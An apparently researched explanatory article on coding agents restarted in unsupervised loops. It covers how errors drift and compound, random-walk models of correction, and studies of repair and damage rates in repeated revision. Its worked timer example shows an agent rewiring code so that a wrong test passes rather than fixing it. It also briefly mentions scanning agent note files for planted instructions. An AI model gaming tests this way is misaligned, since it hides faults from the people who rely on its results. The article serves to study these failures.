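# Coding agents that repeatedly modify their own code without inspection: how errors accumulate and what corrects them

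## How a coding agent comes to work on its own output

A coding agent is a program that connects a large language model (a system trained to continue text and code) to tools for working on software. The model uses these tools to read files, edit code and run commands until it reports that the task is done. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples.

Usually a person asks for a change, the agent works on it for minutes or hours, and the person checks the result before asking for the next one. The software doesn't require this check. A short script can restart the agent on the files it has just changed each time it stops, and keep doing so all night. From the second run onwards, the agent is working on code that an earlier run wrote, including any mistakes. Later runs may find and fix those mistakes, but they may also build on them. The code then moves away from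 what anyone asked for, and nobody is there to notice.

### The inner cycle and the outer loop

The program that runs a coding agent can be small. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, a minimal agent for teaching and research whose main loop takes 18 lines of Python. Ark sends the model its standing instructions, the task and a record of the run so far. The model returns a request for one tool: list the files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, or finish. Ark carries out the request, adds the output to the record and sends everything again. When the model calls the finish tool, it submits its changes and the run ends. If the run reaches a set limit of rounds first, Ark stops with an error.

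The program has to resend everything because a language model is stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one call to the next. Only the record carries information between calls, and it makes up most of the model's *context*, the text in front of it when it produces an answer. Ark holds the record in working memory and never writes it to disk, so each new run starts with an empty record. Ark checks the form of the final patch, but the model determines whether the task is done.

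Valente's own project, Ark, is a fair example of inspected work. Codex wrote almost all of the code, and Valente reviewed it before accepting it. Of the project's 150 commits (saved sets of changes), 55 refactored the code (reorganised it without changing what it does), and only 7% fixed bugs. When nobody reads the code, all that tidying is left undone unless the agent does it.

An *outer loop* is a program that restarts the agent on the files its last run left, without a person prompting each run. An *iteration* is one pass of this loop, from reading the code to leaving it changed. Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, distinguishes the outer loop from the agent's inner cycle, which comes with the product. A user designs the outer loop and wraps it around the product. The essay *The Coming Loop* distinguishes them by what happens when the model reports that it is done.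 In the inner cycle, a person then reviews the work. With an outer loop, the report goes to another piece of software, which may start the agent again.

### The Ralph loop

The simplest outer loop fits on one line. Geoffrey Huntley, a software engineer, named it after Ralph Wiggum, the dim and persistent boy in *The Simpsons*, and Huntley, in *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"*, gives it as a command for Bash, the standard command-line language of Unix systems:

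`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

The first part of the line means "repeat forever". The middle part feeds the text of a file, PROMPT.md, to the agent. When the agent exits, the line starts a new copy and feeds it the same text. The line doesn't test for success or limit the number of rounds, so it runs until somebody interrupts it.

Accounts disagree about when this began. Sawers (2026), in *Unpacking the ‘unpossible’ AI coding logic of Ralph Wiggum*, says that Huntley first described the technique in May 2025, and Conffab's *Origin Story* (2026) also starts in "roughly May". An early user who kept a dated history, Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, saw Huntley demonstrate the loop at a meetup on 19 June 2025 and puts the blog post in July. The dates are compatible if Huntley was already using the loop in May. For the post itself July is the better date, since Dex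 was following the matter at the time. (Dex's copy of the command has Amp, another coding agent, where Huntley's post now has Claude Code. The method is the same.)

Because the prompt never changes, it has to work in every iteration. Huntley's prompt therefore instructs the agent to find its own next job. The agent should study a folder of specifications and a to-do list named fix_plan.md, choose the most important item, search the code before assuming that something is missing, write the feature, and run the tests for the part it changed. Once the tests pass, it should update the list and commit. Huntley insists that each iteration should do only one thing, though the rule may loosen as a project matures, and a later version of the prompt calls for ten.

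Huntley's *i ran Claude in a loop for three months* describes how Claude, run in a loop of this kind, built Cursed, a programming language that resembles Go but uses Gen Z slang for keywords.

### One program, three iterations

A toy example helps show what passes from one iteration to the next. A 2026 workshop at the AI Engineer Europe conference demonstrated the Ralph loop on a deliberately unfinished Pomodoro timer, a program for timing 25-minute stretches of work. Its `start` command writes the starting time to a file, and a single test checks that the timer starts. Suppose a specification asks for three more commands. `status` should show the minutes left, or zero once the session is over. `stop` should write the session's length to a log, capped at 25 minutes. `today` should add up the log.

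In the first iteration, the agent finds that `status` is missing. It writes a function that subtracts the elapsed minutes from 25 but does not stop at zero, so it returns −15 after 40 minutes. The agent also writes a test that checks that the function returns 15 after ten minutes, and the test passes. The agent then commits the code, ticks `status` off the list and exits.

The second iteration starts with an empty conversation. The agent reads the specification, the list and the code, and starts implementing `stop`. It needs the length of the session, so it uses the existing function to get the minutes left and subtracts them from 25. If someone forgets to stop a session until 40 minutes have passed, this gives 25 − (−15) = 40, but the specification requires 25. The agent tries this case, finds 40 sensible for a 40-minute session, and writes a test that expects 40.

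In the third iteration, another fresh agent adds `today`. It notices that the first function can go negative and changes it to stop at zero. This fix is correct and would also have corrected the log, because 25 − 0 = 25, but it makes the test from the second iteration fail. The agent has instructions to leave no failing tests, and nothing in the files explains where the 40 came from. So it assumes the test is correct, adds a second function that measures elapsed time without any limit, and connects `stop` to that one. Every test now passes, but a day with one normal session and one forgotten session adds up to 65 minutes instead of 50.

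When a coding agent is restarted between iterations, only what was saved carries over. *Self-Improving Coding Agents* (Osmani, 2026) lists four records that persist in one widely copied version of the loop: the commit history, a running log of what each iteration tried, a list of tasks marked as done or open, and a file of advice for future runs, usually AGENTS.md. The conversation is lost, along with the agent's reasons for its changes, the output it had looked at and any doubts it had about its work.

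A *test* is a small program that runs part of the code and compares the result with an expected value. An agent can read the tests in its own folder and can write wrong ones, as the agent did for the timer. Researchers who want an independent grade therefore use *hidden tests*, which the agent never sees. For the timer, a hidden test that stopped a session after 40 minutes and expected 25 would have failed from the second iteration on.

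The *reference state* is the behaviour and structure that the code is meant to have, as set by a specification, tests or a person's judgement. *Drift* is a growing departure from that state. The timer drifted in behaviour, since two commands now give wrong totals, and a little in structure, since it now measures sessions in two different ways. A *regression* is a narrower term for a change that breaks behaviour that used to work. The timer has not had one, because `stop` never handled long sessions correctly. If the repair in the third iteration had made `start` crash, that would have been a regression, and the original test would probably have caught it.

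Code is in an *unstable state* when its existing faults make further faults more likely, so that errors grow unless something corrects them. The timer is at least moving toward this state, because the next agent that needs the length of a session will find two functions to choose from and a passing test that supports the wrong one.

### What a fresh conversation clears away

Users of the Ralph loop regard discarding the conversation as its main benefit. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Huntley works with about 170,000 tokens (the word fragments used to measure text length) and reports that results get worse as the space fills. A long session accumulates file listings, abandoned attempts and error messages, and the model rereads all of it at every step. When the space runs out, the agent's software has to summarise or drop the older parts, which is called compaction.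 The original instructions can be lost in the summary, and the agent then follows its own paraphrase of them. Huntley, quoted by Sawers, calls compaction "the devil". A restart avoids both problems because it clears the accumulated text and gives the model the same specification, word for word, every time.

Huntley concedes that reloading the specifications in every iteration is wasteful, and Workroom Productions, which prepared a small hands-on exercise with the loop, judged the loop an inefficient use of tokens. So far, the evidence for fresh starts comes from the experience of people who run such loops rather than from measurements.

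The larger problem is that mistakes become harder to recognize. Within one conversation, an agent's record still shows what it guessed. Once the code is in the files, the next agent can't tell a function based on a guess from any other. Huntley saw this problem and added an instruction to write down, next to each test, why it exists, because "future loops will not have the reasoning in their context window". For the timer, an accurate note such as "Forgotten session, limit not applied" would have alerted the next agent, but a false one such as "Sessions may exceed 25 minutes" would have made things worse.

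Notes are especially influential because many agents load them automatically. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that several add files such as AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md to the model's context, some at the start of a run and some when the agent opens a nearby file. One of the eleven, Hermes, first scans these files and blocks any that seem to contain instructions planted by an attacker, but this scan doesn't catch honest mistakes.

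Huntley's project had lasting faults of this kind. His specification for Cursed gave one keyword two conflicting meanings, and he noticed only after a month, by which time the loop had wasted a lot of work. Starting fresh conversations would not have fixed this as long as each one began by reading the same specification. At other times, the agent searched the code for an existing feature, failed to find it and wrote the feature again.

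Still, a fresh start has one advantage for correction. An agent with no record of having declared the job finished may look at the code again and find a requirement that its predecessor skipped, as the third iteration above did when it found the negative number. The AI Engineer workshop set out to show this with its timer.

### From a one-line script to "loop engineering"

According to Dex, Anthropic released an official Ralph plugin for Claude Code in December 2025. The plugin's page, Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, lists 196,527 installations. The plugin intercepts the agent's attempt to exit and feeds it the prompt again, until the agent prints an agreed phrase such as "DONE" or reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Like the Bash version, it keeps the files and the commit history between rounds, but it also keeps the conversation. Wojcik (2026), in *I mostly stopped using Ralph*, examined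 the plugin's code and found that all the rounds run in one session, so bad decisions from the third round are still in the context during the seventh. Dex had the same complaint, because he values the method for cutting work into small pieces with separate contexts and considers running forever incidental. The name now covers two different procedures, and a result for one may not hold for the other.

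By June 2026 the idea had a name, *loop engineering*, and prominent advocates. *Loop Engineering* (Osmani, 2026) quotes Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, as saying "My job is to write loops". It also quotes Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer, telling programmers to stop prompting agents and instead design loops that prompt them. In Steinberger's example, which Slashdot's *Forget Prompt Engineering* (2026) reproduces from Business Insider, Codex wakes every five minutes to maintain his code and assign work. Cherny had by then not written code by hand for eight months, according to *The head of Claude Code hasn’t ‘written a line of code’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Some commenters on Slashdot pointed out that both men work for companies that sell tokens, which loops use in large numbers. That is a reason to discount their enthusiasm, though the practice clearly exists outside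 those companies too.

Most published loops check their output more than Ralph does. Macedo classified fifty from a public catalogue by the main check each one relies on. Half use a mechanical check with a fixed answer, such as whether a command succeeds, and another fifth apply a rule, such as a coding style enforced by a program. Eleven rely on a second model's opinion, and one relies mainly on a person. Macedo classified the loops by their intended design and did not run them, so the counts don't measure how much the checks catch.

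People who use these loops disagree about whether repetition improves the code. Huntley says he believes in "eventual consistency", meaning that the loop will produce defects, but more iterations with better prompts will remove them. *The Coming Loop* reports nearly the opposite for code that has to last. Models tend to respond to each local failure by adding a local defence, and repeating this in a loop makes the program look sturdier but harder to understand. In the version of his essay that O'Reilly republished, Osmani expects that without his own review his product would end up in "a downward spiral".

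Part of the disagreement arises because people have different loops in mind. Huntley watches the output as it is produced and throws out the to-do list when it goes wrong. He sometimes wakes up to code that no longer compiles and has to choose between restoring an earlier version and writing a prompt to rescue it. He also says that none of this works without an experienced engineer to guide it. His optimism is about a supervised loop, and it gives little reason to expect the same results from an unsupervised one.

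## The random-walk model and what correction does to it

Whether a loop ends in Huntley's "eventual consistency" or Osmani's downward spiral depends on how much error each iteration removes and how much it adds. This relationship can be expressed exactly with a random walk, the standard mathematical model of something that moves by repeated random steps. Nobody seems to have fitted one to the correctness of code in an agent loop, so the numbers below are illustrative and don't predict how far a real project will drift.

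Let *x* be the code's distance from its reference state. The code starts at *x* = 0, each iteration moves it by a random step of size 1, and the loop runs for 100 iterations. For now, *x* lies on a line and can be positive or negative, as when the timer counts too many minutes or too few.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose each step is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Many steps cancel, but rarely all of them. From position *x*, the next squared distance from the start is either (*x* + 1)² or (*x* − 1)², and the average of these is *x*² + 1. The squared distance therefore grows by 1 per iteration on average, so the typical distance after *n* iterations, measured as the square root of the average squared distance (the root mean square), is √*n*. It is 10 after 100 iterations and 20 after 400.

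If each step also has a bias of 0.1, the steps become +1.1 and −0.9. The bias is hard to detect in any one iteration because the random part is much larger. But the bias never cancels, so after 100 iterations it has added 10, as much as the random part. After that, the bias is larger. It has added 40 after 400 iterations, when the random part has added 20, and 1,000 after 10,000 iterations, when the random part has added 100. A trial of ten iterations could easily miss the bias, since by then it has added only 1 and the random part about 3.

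Models do show biases when they revise code, including a tendency to make programs longer. In *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025), Claude's code grew more than 40-fold under vague requests for improvement, and that of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, grew 34-fold. Later versions contained almost no new ideas and were rarely correct.

### Removing a fraction of the distance

Suppose that each iteration begins by removing a fraction *k* of the existing distance and then takes its step:

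new *x* = (1 − *k*) × old *x* + step

The correction gets larger as the code moves away, while the steps stay the same size, so the two eventually balance. If the average squared distance settles at *V*, then *V* = (1 − *k*)²*V* + 1, which gives *V* = 1/(*k*(2 − *k*)). For *k* = 0.1 this is 5.3, a typical distance of 2.3 instead of 10. Running the loop longer doesn't increase that distance. At this rate of correction, half of any error is gone after about seven iterations.

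The same correction keeps the error caused by bias from growing indefinitely. The error levels off at an offset of bias/*k*, where the correction removes as much as the bias adds. With bias and *k* both equal to 0.1, the offset after 100 iterations is 1 instead of 10. More iterations won't remove the remaining offset, because the correction weakens as the offset shrinks while the bias stays constant.

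*Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (2026) arrives at the same formula for groups of language-model agents that write notes to themselves and keep them all without screening. The average error settles at *ν*/*γ*, where *γ* is the fraction of error that an update removes and *ν* is the error that bad notes keep adding. Keeping every note leaves a lasting error only if the bad notes keep adding error at a rate that doesn't fade.

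Correction can also be too strong. If *k* is between 1 and 2, each correction overshoots the target, and above 2 each overshoot is larger than the last. *CyberCorrect* (2026) treats how a model corrects its own answers as this kind of feedback-control problem, and measures how often the corrections converge, overshoot or oscillate.

### When faults breed faults

The model so far assumes that errors don't harm later work. In an unstable state they do, and the simplest way to model this is to let *x* grow by a factor of 1 + *a* in each iteration before the new step is added.

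Even a small *a* of 0.05 multiplies the first error by about 125 over 100 iterations and raises the typical distance to about 411. Most of that distance comes from the earliest errors, which have had the longest time to grow.

With correction, the factor becomes 1 + *a* − *k*, so the distance stays within limits only if *k* is greater than *a*. For *a* = 0.05 and *k* = 0.1, the code settles at a typical distance of 3.2, and a bias of 0.1 leaves an offset of 2. If *k* is 0.04 instead, the typical distance is about 18 after 100 iterations and about 1,000 after 500. The weaker correction might look fine for the first night (100 iterations), since even an uncorrected walk without growth would reach a typical distance of 10 in that time.

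Huntley's "eventual consistency" assumes that *k* exceeds *a*, and Osmani's spiral assumes that *a* exceeds *k*. The model doesn't show which of them is right. Finding out requires measuring how much more often agents fail on code that is already broken, and how much they repair.

### Correction by an unreliable check

An agent can only estimate *x* from test results, a reviewing model's opinion or its own reading of the code, and all of these can be wrong. If the estimate is *x* plus a random error with a typical size of 3, and the agent removes a fraction *k* of the estimate, the average squared distance settles at (1 + 9*k*²)/(*k*(2 − *k*)).

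Full correction (*k* = 1) now leaves a typical distance of 3.2, which is worse than the 2.4 left by removing a tenth. Full correction removes all of the old distance, but it also puts the whole error of the latest check into the code. The best value of *k*, about 0.28, leaves 1.9. Partial correction works better here because it spreads the response over several checks, whose errors partly cancel.

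Another option is to inspect everything at every tenth iteration and leave the loop alone in between. An accurate inspection returns the distance to zero, after which it grows to 3.2 before the next inspection. The typical distance over the whole cycle is 2.3, the same as when removing a tenth of the distance at each iteration. The table compares these policies, assuming that existing faults cause no further growth.

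| Correction | Typical distance, accurate check | Typical distance, check with an error of 3 | Offset from a bias of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, after 100 iterations | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A tenth, every iteration | 2.3 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Three tenths, every iteration | 1.4 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Everything, every iteration | 1 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Everything, every tenth iteration (average over the cycle) | 2.3 | 3.8 | 0.55 |

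So a rare full inspection is competitive only if it is accurate. It does better when existing faults cause new ones, because a complete reset works for any value of *a*, whereas a small regular correction fails once *a* exceeds *k*. However, the distance grows between inspections. With *a* = 0.05, the typical distance just before an inspection is 4.0, and with faster growth there may be little worth keeping by the tenth iteration.

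CNCF's *When AI agents become contributors* (2026), an account of agents working on the open-source project KubeStellar, describes a noisy check in practice. One test of a drag-and-drop feature passed about 85% of the time. A person would have rerun it and moved on, but here the test results determined which changes went in, so the test blocked good changes at random and let weak ones through. The engineer running the project spent three days on that test. In the model, this corresponds to reducing the check's error before correcting more strongly.

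Averaging only helps with random errors. If a check is always wrong by the same amount, the loop moves the code toward the wrong behavior and keeps it there, and stronger correction keeps it closer to that behavior. The timer's test that expected 40 minutes was such a check.

### Bounded levels in conversations

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, applied a model of this type to conversations. It is common to assume that a language model strays further from its instructions the longer a conversation lasts. They proposed that the departure settles at some level instead, and described it with the recurrence

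*D*(*t* + 1) = *D*(*t*) + *g*(*D*(*t*)) + *η*(*t*) − *δ*(*t*)

*D*(*t*) is the departure at turn *t*, *η* is a random disturbance of limited size, and *δ* is the effect of an intervention such as repeating the goal. The function *g* is the systematic change from one turn to the next, which combines bias, growth and self-correction. For example, with a bias of 0.1 and a *k* of 0.1, *g* would be 0.1 − 0.1*D*.

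The paper also derives a bound in which the initial gap from the settled level shrinks by a constant factor each turn until only a remainder due to noise is left. But the derivation assumes that this factor is below 1, which is like assuming that *k* exceeds *a*, so the evidence that conversations settle has to come from the experiments.

For *D*, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The researchers compared the tested model's probabilities with those of GPT-4.1, which was given the same conversation and the original goal. If the two sets of probabilities are identical, the divergence is zero.

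In one experiment, models rewrote a passage over eight turns. Each version had to have exactly three bullet points, an academic tone and a limited length, but new instructions conflicted with these requirements by asking for a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. In the other experiment, models played customers in τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline service conversations. The test models were two sizes of LLaMA 3.1 and Qwen 2 7B, all much less capable than the agents that now run in coding loops. Some runs included two reminders of the goal.

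The divergence did not keep growing in either experiment. For the simulated customers it averaged between 5.8 and 6.9, and reminders lowered it by 6–12%. The models did not necessarily settle at a good level, though. A judging model scored how well the customers kept to their profile and goal, averaging 2.7 to 2.9 out of 5 without reminders and 3.3 to 3.4 with them.

Dongre and colleagues looked for a restoring pull by fitting a straight line to the change in divergence at each turn against the divergence at that turn. In the terms used above, the slope of this line is *a* − *k*. A pure random walk has a slope of zero, and a gentle correction that removes a tenth of the divergence each turn has a slope of −0.1. Their slopes ranged from −0.96 to −2.44. They read the negative values as a restoring force, but a slope of −1 also results if each turn's divergence varies around a fixed level, independently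 of the last. In that case, no divergence has accumulated for a restoring force to correct. Taken literally, the slope of −2.44 would mean overshoots that grow from turn to turn.

The estimates are rough because an eight-turn run contains only seven changes, and even a true random walk tends to produce a negative slope in runs that short. With reminders, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for the smaller LLaMA model but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for the larger one, although the paper describes the shift as consistently downward.

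A more basic reason I expect the results to carry over poorly to code is that the divergence measures only how differently the two models would continue the same conversation, not the mistakes already in it. If the conversation has gone badly wrong but both models would continue it in the same way, the divergence is zero. A mistake in a codebase, by contrast, counts toward *x* until someone removes it.

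In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured accumulated damage directly. They had 19 models edit real documents from 52 fields and then reverse each edit, with every instruction in a separate session. A perfect model would restore the original, so any remaining difference is damage. GPT 5.4 had lost 5.7% of the content after two interactions and 28.5% after twenty. The loss grew fivefold over ten times as many interactions, whereas square-root growth would give about threefold and a steady bias tenfold. In runs of 100 interactions, the loss slowed but did not level off. Part of the slowing may be because a damaged document has less left to lose.

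Python was the exception, as 17 of the 19 models completed the twenty interactions with essentially no loss. The files were short and the edits reversible, so the result is weak evidence about growing codebases, but it does show that the document figures should not be applied to code.

### Where code departs from the model

Researchers modelled the size of software as a random walk before coding agents existed. In *Hard and soft bounds in the evolution of Ubuntu packages*, Gherardi, Mandrà and colleagues (2013) analysed about 370,000 changes in package size between releases of Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. Their model multiplies each package's size by a random factor at every release, with a fixed minimum size and a limit on how much large packages can grow at once. Starting from the first release, it accurately reproduced the distribution of sizes eight years later. This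 supports a random walk for *x* only indirectly, because people maintained these packages and the model describes their size rather than their correctness.

The Ubuntu data do conflict with the assumption of equal steps. Most changes were tiny, but a few were so large that a single one can outweigh all the others combined, and the square-root rule then fails. In Laban and colleagues' documents, about 80% of the damage similarly came from occasional round trips that each lost at least ten percentage points, with near-perfect rounds in between. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, cites the same pattern in a simulated vending-machine business, where capable models usually make a profit but every model has some runs that collapse. An average over many runs can therefore look like a smooth decline even though hardly any single run declines smoothly.

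A line is also too simple a space, because code can be wrong in many independent ways. An error in the timer's log doesn't cancel an error in its display. With many dimensions, the typical distance after 100 random steps is still 10, but returning to the reference state by chance is much less likely. From a distance of 10, half of all random steps on a line bring the code closer to the reference state, compared with only about 6% in a space of 1,000 dimensions.

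Most random changes to a program make it worse. *Software Mutational Robustness* (2012) tested randomly altered programs and found that a little over 30% of the changes left all the tests passing. It also found variants hundreds of edits away from the original that still passed. The number of changed lines is therefore a poor measure of *x*, at least for behaviour.

An agent's edits are far better than random ones, but its mistakes aren't independent. *Articulate but Wrong* (2026) examined how eleven models convert code from Python 2 to Python 3. Dividing 7 by 2 gives 3 in Python 2 but 3.5 in Python 3, and when code relied on the old rule, the models changed the program's behaviour 57% of the time. They tended to fail on the same pieces of code, with an average correlation of 0.52 between pairs of models. Errors like these act as a bias. A second model used as a check may well share them,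 and if it does, asking it repeatedly won't average them out.

Steps also depend on each other because the parts of a program do. In the model of *Punctuated Equilibrium in Software Evolution*, which also predates coding agents, a programmer always changes the worst-looking line, which alters the quality of the lines connected to it. One of those may then need changing, so edits come in avalanches. The model is theoretical, but programmers often see similar behaviour when they change a widely used function.

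*Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026), the closest experiment to a random walk on code, found that language models' changes don't follow a random walk. The experiment had models alter a small program 300 times in a row and kept every valid result, good or bad. For comparison, it also replaced randomly chosen parts of the same programs with random code. The random procedure visited about 143 different program structures per run, while the median run with a language model visited about ten. Some language model runs ended up switching back and forth between two programs. The prompt and the model made a large difference, and GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on kept finding new structures almost throughout. The programs were written in a tiny language for steering an agent around a grid, and the study looked only at their form.

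Ordinary code shows a similar pull. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026), in *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, asked GPT-5.1 to improve the readability of 230 pieces of Java code five times in a row. The first pass changed 55% of the lines and the fifth only 8%. Versions that started with meaningless names or without comments ended up close to the others. When the prompt asked for better names, however, the model kept renaming things. Tacheny (2025), in *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models*, found the same dependence on the prompt in ordinary text. One model's output stabilized when it repeatedly paraphrased a sentence but kept drifting when it repeatedly negated one.

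This pull resembles correction, but it moves the code toward forms that the model tends to produce, which may differ from the reference state. GPT-5.1 removed most of the comments, which may have held the only record of why a line was there. It also occasionally broke working code, even as the text became more stable. A loop whose changes keep shrinking may have reached either the right program or a wrong one that the model tends to produce.

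Telling these apart requires measuring *x*, which the usual test score does only crudely. As *Obey, Diverge, Collapse* (2026) points out, a pass rate records that code fails but not how far it has moved from the problem it was meant to solve. A program that needs one character changed can fail the same test as one that needs a complete rewrite. Most experiments on repeated revision therefore count how often a revision fixes incorrect code and how often it breaks correct code, rather than estimating *k* or the size of a step.

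## Repeated revision without a test to answer to

In the simplest unchecked loop, a model receives some code with a request to fix or improve it, then receives its own revision with the same request. It gets no test report, and often no description of what the code should do. A revision may repair broken code, but it can at best preserve the behaviour of code that already works.

### The repair rate and the damage rate

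Let the *repair rate* α be the chance that one revision makes a wrong program right, and the *damage rate* β the chance that it makes a right program wrong. If a share *q* of a large set of programs is correct, then after one more revision

new *q* = *q*(1 − β) + (1 − *q*)α

The share changes by (1 − *q*)α − *q*β, which is zero when *q* = α/(α + β). On average, another revision helps below that level and does harm above it. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) use this threshold in *Looping Is Not Reliability* to argue that a good repair rate is not enough to justify continuing. When most of the code already works, even a modest damage rate can outweigh a good repair rate.

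The share also ends up at the same level, because each revision multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − α − β. This resembles the random walk with correction, with α + β in the role of *k*, but the pull is toward a fixed mixture of right and wrong programs instead of the reference state.

For example, one small model discussed below had α = 0.041 and β = 0.424, so the share of correct programs approaches 0.041/0.465, or 8.8%. If every program is correct at the start, 57.6% are still correct after one revision, 34.9% after two and 22.8% after three. If every program is wrong at the start, the share that is correct rises to 4.1%, 6.3% and 7.5% over the same three revisions. After ten revisions, both shares are within 0.2 percentage points of the limit.

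Making the model more cautious doesn't necessarily raise the limit. If it edits half as often, and so repairs and damages programs half as often, α/(α + β) stays the same and the programs just take longer to reach it. Raising the limit requires information that separates right programs from wrong ones, so that the model edits mainly the wrong ones.

### Fixing bugs without knowing what the program is for

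Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, measured both rates with no feedback. They took 20 programming-contest problems and 40 C++ submissions to each, some correct and some wrong. The median program was about 40 lines long. A program counted as correct only if it passed every hidden test for its problem, with an average of 23 tests per problem.

The models were two small ones, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's open Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The prompt said that the program might or might not contain bugs. The prompt left out the contest problem and all earlier versions, so the model had to guess the program's purpose from the code.

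The models revised in two formats. For single edits, the model could either answer that there were no bugs or name the most important one and give a passage to find and its replacement, which a script applied. For whole-file rewrites, it returned the complete program. The researchers ran each format at two *temperatures*. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token, and at 0 the model always picks the most probable token.

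The table gives the repair rate and then the damage rate. The last column is the limit that the two-state model implies for the rates at temperature 0.

| Model and format | Starting programs | α / β at temperature 0 | α / β at temperature 0.7 | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, single edits | Correct | 0.062 / 0.293 | 0.020 / 0.216 | 0.17 |
| Gemini, single edits | Wrong | 0.023 / 0.261 | 0.007 / 0.187 | 0.08 |
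| Gemini, whole file | Correct | 0.040 / 0.165 | 0.003 / 0.015 | 0.20 |
| Gemini, whole file | Wrong | 0.101 / 0.073 | 0.004 / 0.005 | 0.58 |
| Qwen, single edits | Correct | 0.041 / 0.424 | 0.005 / 0.190 | 0.09 |
| Qwen, single edits | Wrong | 0.004 / 0.440 | 0.000 / 0.391 | 0.01 |
| Qwen, whole file | Correct | 0.016 / 0.099 | 0.008 / 0.016 | 0.14 |
| Qwen, whole file | Wrong | 0.019 / 0.063 | 0.001 / 0.003 | 0.23 |

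Damage exceeded repair in 15 of the 16 pairs. The exception was Gemini rewriting whole files that started out wrong, at temperature 0, where the difference was less than two standard errors. Single edits did far more damage than rewrites. The rates were lower at temperature 0.7, probably in part because those runs lasted up to 100 rounds, many of which changed nothing that mattered.

The table also shows a weakness of the two-state model, which assumes that only the program's current correctness matters. With single edits at temperature 0, Qwen repaired 4.1% of wrong programs in runs that started from correct code, but only 0.4% in runs that started from wrong code. This is probably because a program Qwen has just broken may be one edit away from working, while a failed contest entry may need a different algorithm. The 8.8% limit therefore indicates the direction of change but poorly predicts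 where a particular set of programs will end up.

Wang-Lin and colleagues also looked inside Qwen for the source of the needless edits. They found a direction in the model's activations that separated code it classified as buggy from code it classified as clean. When they pushed the activations toward "clean", the model stopped editing completely, which preserved every correct program but left every wrong one unfixed.

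### Fixed points and cycles

At temperature 0 the same input always produces the same output. Because the prompt contains only the current program, any version that comes up a second time leads to the same next version as before. The run would repeat itself from then on, so the researchers stopped it at the first repeated version.

If the repeating part is a single version, it is a *fixed point*. The code can stop changing because the model reported no bugs, but also because it replaced a passage with an identical one or tried to replace a passage that didn't exist. In some runs the output degenerated into the same comment over and over. A fixed point therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model found no bugs or that the code is correct.

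A longer repeating part is called a *cycle*. In one example, Gemini changed the formula for the length of a domain name from *l* − *k* + 1 to *l* − *k*, and in the next round changed it back. Both times it reported a bug and gave reasons against the formula it then put in. Single edits led to more and longer cycles than whole-file rewrites did. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a rewrite lets the model keep the program's logic consistent, whereas a single edit often needs a second edit to compensate for it.

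Some cycles alternate between a correct and an incorrect program. If such a cycle has two versions, whether the final code works depends on whether the loop ran for an odd or even number of rounds.

The current program completely determines the next revision, unlike in a basic random walk, where each step is independent of the current position and the typical distance from the start keeps growing. A run caught in a two-step cycle is no further from its start after 1,000 rounds than after two, and its errors stay at whatever level they had reached when the cycle began. Any deterministic reviser working on files of limited length must eventually enter a cycle, because it can produce only finitely many files.

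A Ralph loop is less likely to repeat itself exactly, because its model normally samples with some randomness and its notes and commit history change between iterations. Partial reversals are still common, as the refactoring experiments below show.

### Finding a correct program and losing it

Gao and colleagues forced Qwen2.5-7B to revise wrong versions of 30 short Python functions three times each. The functions came from HumanEval, a standard set of programming exercises. Six conditions differed in what the model learned from the tests it was allowed to see. Five repetitions gave 900 runs, or 150 per condition. Hidden tests helped decide whether the result was correct.

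In one condition, the model received an up-to-date *trace*, a report listing up to three failing cases. In another, it received no test information. The table compares these two conditions.

| Revision | Correct now, with trace | Correct at least once, with trace | Correct now, no test information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.687 |
| 2 | 0.673 | 0.847 | 0.687 |
| 3 | 0.693 | 0.853 | 0.707 |

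With traces, the share of runs that had ever produced a correct program kept rising while the share that still had one fell. By the end, 16% of the runs had produced a correct program and then lost it. Reporting the best version from each run would hide this loss.

The fall from 0.820 to 0.673, however, occurred in runs that had a test report, while the runs without one held steady. The experiment shows that a loop forced to keep revising can lose a correct program, but it doesn't show that a lack of feedback causes the loss.

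The counts also allow a check of the two-state model. After the first revision with traces, 123 of the 150 programs were correct. The second revision repaired 4 of the other 27 and broke 26 of the 123, so α was about 0.15 and β about 0.21. These rates give a threshold of 0.41. The share of correct programs was 0.82, twice the threshold, so the model correctly predicts a fall. At the same rates, the third revision should have lowered the share to 0.58, but it rose slightly. The repair rate also dropped from 0.82 in the first revision to 0.15 in the second, presumably because the easy programs were already fixed. Rates measured in one round therefore can't safely be used to predict the next hundred.

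In a related experiment, mainly about outdated test reports, Gao and colleagues had models revise a fixed set of starting programs once. Outdated reports did more damage than having no report. Without test information, the 7B model broke none of 135 correct programs and repaired 97 of 135 wrong ones, while a 14B Qwen model broke 10 and repaired 126. These results are nearly the reverse of those for the contest programs.

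Two differences probably explain much of this. HumanEval functions normally come with a description of what they should do, whereas Wang-Lin and colleagues gave their models none. Gao and colleagues also used only functions that the 7B model had already repaired at some point, which makes the repair rates look better. Even so, "no test" covers very different situations, and a model that knows what the code is for can do fairly well without one.

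### Requests to improve rather than repair

Unlike a request to fix a bug, a request to "make this more readable" has no clear stopping point, so the model has to decide when the code is good enough.

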